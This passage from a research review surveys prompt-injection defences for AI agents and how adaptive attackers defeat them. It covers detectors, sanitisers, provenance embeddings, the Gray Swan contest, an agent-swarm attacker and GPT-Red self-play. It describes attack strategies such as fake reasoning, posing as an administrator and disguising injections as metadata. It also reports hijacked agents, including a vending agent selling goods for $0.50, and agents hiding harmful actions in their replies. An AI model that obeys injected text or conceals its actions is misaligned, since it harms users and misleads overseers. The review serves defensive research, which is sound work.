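| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
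| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, letting 71% through, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent could finish. The Protect AI detector reduced that number just as much and still let 90% of attacks through.

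The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case, mostly by imitating a system prompt. It also bypassed Data Sentinel every time. In that test it had to turn one classification task into another, so it redefined the task and kept the original question as a minor consideration. The detector model still repeated its key. MELON failed 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B even when the attacker knew nothing about it. An attacker who knew how it worked soon found instructions that apply only if the task is something other than a summary. These don't trigger in MELON's second run, and the failure rate rose to 95%. Attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

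The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person broke each of them, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, so one skilled person can match a good automated attacker, but the other two did worse than the search.

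These numbers all come from tests of models from 2025 or earlier. Developers now use automated attackers to train their frontier models. When Kurakin and colleagues retested the same 80 scenarios in November 2026, an attacker with 25 queries succeeded in only six. Earlier, against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches had needed 13 queries or fewer.

### Why rewording works

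*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures to the fact that each defence judges whether untrusted text looks or behaves like a known injection, while the attacker controls that text. A detector trained on commands can miss the same goal phrased as a description of what a team has agreed. Sandwiching puts more weight on the user's task, so the attacker presents the theft as a step that the task requires. Training on examples from a few templates has a similar problem, because the model learns to ignore only those templates.

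He and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models with seven defences. On Qwen3 4B, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that rise may come from the choice of scenarios, since they ran the fixed attacks on 420 and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable.

They also trained a defence of their own, RETA, which has the model reason at each step about whether its next tool call follows from the user's request. An attacker who writes an email can't reword that request. The training examples came from an attacking model that was rewarded for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA. The result is promising, but the designers of the broken defences had also reported low attack success rates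 from their own tests.

Testing only against fixed attacks can also make the weaker defence look stronger. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to behave as if an injection weren't there. The first trains the model to give the answer it would have given to the clean prompt, meaning the same prompt without the injection. The second trains the model's internal vectors to match those for the clean prompt at the last few tokens before the answer begins. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first method and 37.0% against the second.

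### Filtering the output

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reported that, in more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, the only kind of defence to survive was an output filter, ordinary application code that checks the model's reply before the user sees it. The study covered direct injection, in which a user tries to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, and an attacking model sent ten messages per round and refined the best ones. The first near-complete leak came in round 39 with input screening, round 49 with written security rules, round 84 with delimiters, round 247 with priority labels in the prompt and round 277 with sandwiching. Most of these defences had looked strong after 25 rounds.

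Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks with the output filter, but this follows almost directly from the set-up. The filter blocks replies that contain pieces of the system prompt, and the researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained such a piece word for word. They acknowledge that a secret encoded in base64 or spelled out letter by letter could pass the filter. Their scoring would also have missed it.

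An output filter is useful for catching a short list of known strings, such as passwords and access tokens, because a prompt can't change the result of a string comparison. It can't recognise a paraphrase, and a filter that checks only replies to the user doesn't stop a tool call that forwards contracts to someone else.

Deep and colleagues also tested all the other defences together, without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30, so no secret leaked in full. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they present the experiments as proof that a model can't protect itself. This result supports layered defences more than that conclusion suggests. However, Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and still got past them.

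### Cleaning tool results

A sanitiser removes suspected instructions from untrusted text and passes on the rest. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite every tool result in light of the user's task. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 58% to zero. The share of tasks the agent solved under attack rose from 50% to 69%, because it could carry on working after the injection was removed. With no attack, the share solved fell from 83% to 74%, and adding a second model to strip private details from outgoing tool calls reduced it further to 58%.

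Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own sanitiser in three stages on the Slack tasks, moving to a harder stage only when the previous one failed. Known attacks never worked. Templates that disguise the injection as routine metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy, succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an attacking model with ten rounds of feedback succeeded in another 17.5%. The total was 30%, compared with 75.5% for PromptArmor, which finds and deletes suspicious passages. They think rewriting helps because it depends less on recognising the exact passage. However, ten rounds is a small budget, and the sanitiser is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text.

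*MINE* (2026) describes a sanitiser that needs no training and removes passages it scores as irrelevant to the question. Its designers tested it by placing two on-topic injections at opposite ends of each document, which gave the attacker two chances to get past the filter. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on one question-answering set and 23.2% on a harder version. The attacker knew the algorithm but used only this design, so a longer search could well find a more effective attack.

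### What the defences cost in fidelity

Suppose the user asks the assistant to translate an email that includes the sentence "Please send the signed form to Maria by Friday." An assistant that drops the sentence avoids following a stranger's instruction but spoils the translation. The attack success rate is the same for this output as for a correct translation.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test cases that distinguish whether a model obeys inserted text, treats it as data, or ignores it. In one, the model has to list the universities in a passage that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. They define security as the share of cases in which the model does not obey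 the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore it.

None of the 48 configurations did well on both fidelity and security. Adding SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B raised security from 47.8% to 99.3% but lowered fidelity from 96.5% to 71.0%. Every defence tested made models ignore more text, some more than others, including two that mark a token's provenance in its embedding. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens both brought Llama 3.1 8B's obedience to inserted instructions close to zero. Of the cases in which the model had originally obeyed, SecAlign turned 54% into correct processing and 37% into omissions, compared with 27% and 60% for DefensiveTokens.

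How much omission is acceptable depends on the job. If α is the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of losing a harmless passage, Hermon and colleagues show that the software should drop the passage when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

For an agent that can move money, a hijack might be 99 times as harmful as losing a legitimate sentence, in which case the agent should drop any text with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. The threshold rises to 99% if losing the sentence is 99 times as harmful as a hijack, as it might be for a translator.

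Some of the loss comes from how developers train the defences. SecAlign rewards a model for not obeying injected instructions but never teaches it to keep the injected text. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B version further to prefer processing that text correctly over omitting it, and omitting it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training excluded, correct processing rose from 43.2% to 80.6% while obedience fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. They used only fixed insertions, so nobody yet knows whether a model that keeps more of the text is easier for an adaptive attacker to hijack.

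### Attacks on what web agents see

Web agents often work from screenshots, so an attacker can also mislead them through what a page displays. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in requests, security checks or offers. The button leads to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download, but the screenshot doesn't show the destination. This is close to phishing, and many people would click too. An attacking model could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements.

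That average is weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems, because the original pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time against the undefended agent, a small open model called Qwen3-VL-8B, and most of the defences barely changed this. The main exception was SnapGuard, a screenshot detector. For agents that receive page elements, it cut the original pop-ups' success rate to 15.9%, largely because a check on image complexity reacted to plain borders in the screenshots. Revised pop-ups succeeded 80.6% of the time.

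Zhang and colleagues retrained another detector on their attack pages, which reduced the success rate of the original pop-ups to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, apparently because it had learned to recognise pop-ups more than attacks.

### What detectors still stop

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. The best evidence for this is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected injections from web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. It paired each attacked page with a copy without the injection and trained a small text detector on the pairs. The detector's published accuracy implies that it caught 92% to 98% of the attacked test pages,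 depending on the page format, and it flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model tested as a detector, flagged about 14% of harmless pages.

These rates are probably somewhat flattering. To find the injections, the team used an existing classifier and a list of known phrases, then kept only pages that several language models agreed were attacks, so the test excluded any injection subtle enough to escape all of them. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, as in the earlier example, even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would produce about 14 false alarms for every correct one.

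The injections from real websites were also weak and succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged, so most of what a detector catches would have failed anyway. Across a large number of hostile pages, a few percent is still many successful attacks, and a detector that takes little compute can probably prevent most of them. But when the team let an attacking model revise the same injections in response to the agent's behaviour, the average success rate rose to 79%.

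## Prevention rates of 2026 models as attackers gain skill and attempts

Developers have kept training their models on new attacks since Nasr and colleagues broke the defences of 2025. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest, the Gray Swan arena, succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The only adaptive attack they could find with published code succeeded against a previous-generation Gemini model in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. But when they built a stronger attacker, it succeeded against every model they tried, and against most of them in at least 90% of scenarios.

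### The Gray Swan arena

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a contest in late 2025 with several developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as a shop's or a clinic's software, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

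Each scenario begins partway through a conversation, after the user has asked for something harmless and the agent has started work. The contestant fills a gap in the text that the agent reads next. In one scenario, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the contestant tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, which a real attacker rarely would. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if code found the harmful tool call and a language model judged that the agent's final reply didn't reveal the attack.

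The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The published rates count an attempt as successful only if the model took the harmful action and also concealed it in its reply. Opus 4.5 concealed the action only about 24% of the times it took it, so contestants got it to act harmfully roughly four times as often as the 0.5% suggests. Successes against each model rose almost in proportion to attempts throughout, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

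Success rates also varied by setting. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-using agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect that these more closely resemble the models' safety training data. The order differed for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% and 1.1% of attempts succeeded, respectively.

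### What a transferred attack tests

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). They succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. A rate below 1% is a large improvement on these results.

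This result is weaker than it sounds, though, because a new model can score well by resisting attacks that would fail against a strong model anyway. The collection holds up to nine attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, so most of them came from models that broke easily. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

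The attacks are also static, since nobody revised them against the new model. A few were quite general. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who has seen that template can train against it, and Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models for this purpose. The contest data therefore mostly measures resistance to known attacks and provides little evidence about resistance to new ones.

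Gray Swan has repeated the test to keep it current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and has since organised a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents. The bounty matters because the first contest tested models alone, after Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off any filters that normally run alongside them.

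### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues wanted an attacker that would keep improving against the model it was attacking. They used Gemini to generate 249 imaginary tools in 53 fields, from banking to thermostats, and built 100 scenarios from them. In each, the user's task requires tools from one field, and the attacker's goal requires a single call to a tool from another. The attacker writes a passage into the result of the user's last tool call. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the attacker's tool in its next turn with all the arguments correct, allowing for small differences in wording.

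Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, search for that passage. Each agent can test 20 candidates on the model, for a total of 320 queries. A failed attempt still earns a partial score, 0.4 for calling the right tool and more for each correct argument, so the agents can tell when they are getting closer. They see the best candidates so far on a leaderboard and leave notes on a shared whiteboard. Each team starts with a strategy from a database that the researchers built during earlier runs against an older Gemini model.

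The tests ran without the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models, and the attackers could not see the defending model's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which no attack succeeded. The first three columns of results cover only the first 150 queries.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, all 320 queries |
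|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Each Gemini generation did about as well as the previous one or much better, and Gemini 4 Argon did far better than any other model. The three open-weight models in the bottom rows are strong on ordinary benchmarks but had almost no resistance, even to the weakest attacker. General capability evidently doesn't make a model resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found much the same in the contest, where a model's family predicted its robustness better than its score on a hard science test did.

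### Capability of the attacker

Gemini 4 Argon's resistance over 150 queries fell from 100% to 87% when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker with Gemini 4 Argon itself. The same change lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance more, from 73% to 34%. A model that nobody can break when its developer tests it may therefore be breakable months later by a newer attacker.

The transcripts give some idea of what the stronger attacker did differently. It checked the leaderboard more often once the prepared strategies had run out, so the agents converged sooner on a promising approach. It was also better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task, and at wording the request so that the model did not treat it as suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues also compared five models' success as attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to find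 and exploit software flaws. Gemini 4 Argon led on both by a wide margin. The other four models ranked only loosely alike on the two measures, so this small sample is weak evidence for a general link between the two skills.

An outsider could not easily reproduce the strongest attack, because it also used Gemini, without safety classifiers, as the attacker. Open-weight models are a better guide to what anyone can do today. With GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 as the attacker, the swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries. That rate is much more reassuring for Gemini users, at least until open-weight models catch up.

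Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read its reasoning, which is a reason to hide it. The main tests also froze the database of strategies. Kurakin and colleagues separately tried starting with an empty database and adding each new success as the swarm moved from one scenario to the next. With Gemini 4 Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance fell to 5%, compared with 35% when the database stayed empty. Real attackers keep what works, so the main results probably overstate resistance in this respect.

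### The effect of more attempts

Gemini 4 Argon held out in 87 of the 100 scenarios over the first 150 queries. If every query had the same small chance of success, the share still unbroken after 320 would be

0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.74

The measured share was 66%. The swarm broke 13 scenarios with its first 150 queries. If its chance of success had stayed constant, it would have broken about 13 more with the remaining 170, but it broke 21.

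Differences between scenarios can't explain this. They make repeated attempts less effective, so more than 74% should have survived. The most likely explanation is that the agents' later queries were better than their early ones, because they had scores and notes to work from. The counts are small, so luck may account for part of the gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no such acceleration. It was at 34% after 150 queries, which predicts the 10% measured after 320.

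Even so, an evaluator who tests a strong model with 150 queries and extrapolates at a constant rate could be too optimistic about how the model will handle further queries. There is also no reason to treat 320 queries (20 for each of 16 agents) as a natural limit, since a criminal with a budget could buy many more.

### Whether harmless goals overstate the danger

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for the attacks so that a model could not pass merely by recognising a crime. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios, but because the goals were harmless, this figure does not estimate how often the model would assist with a crime such as theft.

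Their AgentDojo retest used harmful goals and allows a rough comparison. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 92.5% of scenarios, with only 6 of 80 broken. On the harmless goals, it resisted the same attacker in only 10.6% of scenarios. The AgentDojo run also allowed 25 queries instead of 150 and left Google's external defences on, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the goals. The comparison still suggests that the harmless test is much harder for a model to pass.

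But many harmful actions look harmless. Marking an email as read is routine for an assistant, yet in the Gray Swan scenario the user loses a contract because of it. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from Glukhov and colleagues, in which listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each ordinary tasks but together make a ransomware attack. A model that resists only instructions that look criminal has no protection against such attacks. The harmless goals seem a fair test of resistance to them, and in one respect a lenient one, because the requested action is unrelated to the user's task and should stand out.

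Other features of the study do exaggerate the risk. The swarm can replay a fixed conversation 320 times, while a stranger who writes to an email assistant has to guess what the user will ask and what else is in the inbox. The study also counts a scenario as broken after a single success. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that had worked once often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model, though they still succeeded at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who finds a text that works in testing may therefore need to send it more than once.

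The 66% figure seems to understate the prevention rate for blatant theft from a Gemini user in 2026. But it is the best available measure of whether the model can identify whose instructions to follow, and it shows that even a very well-trained model can't do so reliably under attack.

### GPT-Red and training by self-play

A fixed collection of known attacks teaches a model little about new ones, so OpenAI has tried training models against an attacker that also learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other.

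A round of this self-play goes as follows:

1. The software picks a task, a defending model, an attacker's goal and one place where an outsider could write, such as an email body or a web page.
2. The attacker drafts a text and tries it on the defender. Sometimes it can see everything the defender did in response. It revises the text as often as its budget allows and then submits a final version.
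3. Automatic checks reject any attack that goes beyond what a real outsider could change, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
4. The software inserts the final text and lets the defender carry on with the task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. The training algorithm updates both models.

Without the second half of the defender's reward, a model could learn to resist injections by stopping work whenever it read an email. Using several defenders also matters, because in early runs with only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. With nine, it learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

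In smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust to new attacks than defenders trained against a fixed one. OpenAI then scaled up the method, training GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red is a capable attacker. On scenarios from the 2025 Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 defending, it succeeded in far more cases than the human contestants had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over a messaging service. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. Its message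 included invented details that made it appear to come from an administrator.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which made it much more resistant. The clearest gain was against fake reasoning, in which the injected text imitates the model's own train of thought. This was the most successful strategy in the Gray Swan contest, and it exploits the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues measured. In direct injection tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios, which neither had seen in training, its average success rate was below 4%. None of the human attacks from the 2025 contest still worked, though the automatic grader had wrongly counted one as a success.

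It is harder to say how well these results would hold against a different attacker, because GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and also conducted most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues did make the tests harder than the training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and left whole types of task, including coding agents, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out sets, and some of the failures were due to faulty labels. The human attacks did not come from GPT-Red, but they were old and nobody had revised them. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness remains far from solved and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and long conversations. The agent swarm would be a good independent test, but Kurakin and colleagues ran it only on Gemini and open-weight models.

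### Rates that developers publish

Developers report injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic gives the most detail. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card separates results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives benchmark scores without separating them by type of agent. In Anthropic's results, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

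Those three numbers are unusually useful because they show the effects of both repeated attempts and safeguards on one system. Without safeguards, about a fifth of the cases withstood every attempt, as in CAISI's repeated tests. The safeguards roughly doubled that share, to about 43%. They were clearly worth having, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in more than half of the cases.

Newer Claude models have done better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), reviewing that model's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, without the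 safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

OpenAI added results to its GPT-5.6 system card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates for the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through emails, web pages, files and tool results, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. A low success rate for direct attacks evidently does not indicate the risk for an agent that reads other people's text.

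| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, February 2026 | One type of agent, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude, February 2026 | Same, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude, February 2026 | Same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
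| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks on agents | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulated tools, harmless goals, safeguards off | 150 | 13% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Same, safeguards off | 320 | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The table can't be used to rank the developers because its figures measure different things. OpenAI's 3.77% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the Gemini figures are shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success after about 18 tries. The attackers' goals also differ. OpenAI's attackers try to steal data or run hostile code, while the swarm tries to make the model do something harmless.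 Each developer also picks its own attacker, and the swarm results show how much that choice can affect the measured rate.

The 0.41% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If it is the share of scenarios that broke at least once in 200 attempts, it is an excellent result. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker would break about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The fall from 2.09% is an improvement either way, because it compares two models under the same test.

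The Anthropic and OpenAI rows also describe models that their developers have since replaced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer pair that Anthropic released in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, covers a model newer than GPT-5.6. The two 5.2 models are the same model with different safeguards, including Fable's extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A difference between them in an injection test would therefore reflect the software around the model more than its training.

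## Transformers modified to mark where each token came from

The software around a model can usually track where each piece of text came from. An email program, for example, can separate what its user typed from what a stranger sent. A standard transformer receives this information only through markers in the token sequence, and the style of a passage can affect the model more than the markers do. Several research groups have therefore changed the network so that each token carries a label for its source. A stranger can't forge the label by writing something in an email, because it is stored separately from the text.

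One of the smallest changes, described in *LTBD* (2026), is to train four delimiters placed around the trusted instruction and the untrusted data, leaving the rest of the model frozen. Other designs mark every token, and some also use the mark to control what the model attends to.

### A learned vector for each source

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a vector to each token's embedding before the first layer:

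x_i = E[t_i] + S[r_i]

Here E[t_i] is the usual embedding of token t_i, r_i is the token's source, and S is a table with one learned vector for each of four sources: the system prompt, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The word "forward" in a stranger's email therefore enters the network as a different vector from the same word in the user's request. With 4,096-entry embeddings, the table adds only 16,384 parameters to a model with billions.

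The model has not yet learned to use the new vectors, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on labelled examples. They tested Llama 2 13B on 208 requests whose data contained an instruction to print a particular word. When the training examples contained no attacks, four fixed attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time with special delimiters alone and 33.7% with both delimiters and source vectors. With attacks in the training data, both versions resisted almost every attack. In a harder test, which put the injection at both ends of the data, the vectors lowered the success rate from 17.1% to 9.7%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

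The vectors seem to help only when used with the delimiters. On a wider set of 17 attacks, again with no attacks in training, the attacks succeeded about 75% of the time with neither defence, with the vectors alone or with the delimiters alone, and about 49% of the time with both. Wu and colleagues don't explain this, but they recommend using the two together.

They also had GPT-4o revise attacks on Llama 3 8B after each failure. The vectors lowered the attacks' success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% in a model trained on ordinary conversations, but only from 34.6% to 30.3% in one that had already been trained on attacks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited robustness to adaptive attacks.

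### A fixed rotation

Zverev and colleagues found that the effect of these vectors fades inside the network. They trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's internal vectors. With Wu's design, the classifier was always right at the input, but in later layers it did about as well as on an ordinary model. ASIDE, their own design, kept the two kinds of token easier to separate throughout.

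ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the entries into pairs and changes each pair by the rule

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

A 90-degree rotation turns the two-number embedding (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length and is at a right angle to the original, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation also preserves relations between data tokens. The dot product of (3, 1) and (2, 4) is 10, and so is the dot product of their rotated versions, (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about how words relate to each other. The rotation has no learned parameters, and on Qwen3 8B an angle of 90 degrees worked better than the seven others that Zverev and colleagues tried.

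The ASIDE paper fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of which contained attacks. The comparison models had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. The SEP test places an unrelated question in either the instruction or the data, and a model scores well if it answers only in the first case. ASIDE raised this separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The models mostly stayed as useful as before, although Mistral 7B answered the question only 25.3% of the time when it was in the instruction, down from 45.0%.

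The effect on attacks varied much more. BIPIA-text hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables. StruQ's out-of-distribution set puts the same instruction at the start and end of the data.

| Model | BIPIA-text, ordinary | BIPIA-text, ASIDE | StruQ out-of-distribution, ordinary | StruQ out-of-distribution, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 45.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 51.2% |
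| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 4.1% | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 14.5% | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 2.8% | 45.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 0.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |
| Average | 14.7% | 4.9% | 45% | 36% |

Nearly all of the fall from 45% to 36% comes from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models barely improved, from 50.2% to 49.4%.

The rotation does affect behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words their unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed them almost twice as often. But all the attacks were fixed and each test was a single exchange, so these results don't show how ASIDE would perform in an agent.

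Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later added ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, in *Heads of Security*, and found that the modified model could no longer call tools properly. It solved about 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. On a hard multiple-choice exam, it matched the original model when the prompt contained only the question, but with five worked examples added it scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the original. Three of ASIDE's designers took part in the study and the team tried several ways to adapt the method, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the failure. The team suspects that the training caused it, because it changes every weight but uses only short, single exchanges. Fine-tuning on tool use might repair the damage, but ASIDE in this form would not work for an email assistant.

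### Repeating the mark at every layer

If a mark at the input fades, an obvious remedy is to apply it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer its own table of source vectors. If x_ij is the vector for token i on its way into layer j, the layer instead receives

x′_ij = x_ij + S_j[r_i]

The AIR method adds about 400,000 parameters to an eight-billion-parameter model. Its designers compare it to the way many modern transformers supply word-order information in every layer, not only at the input.

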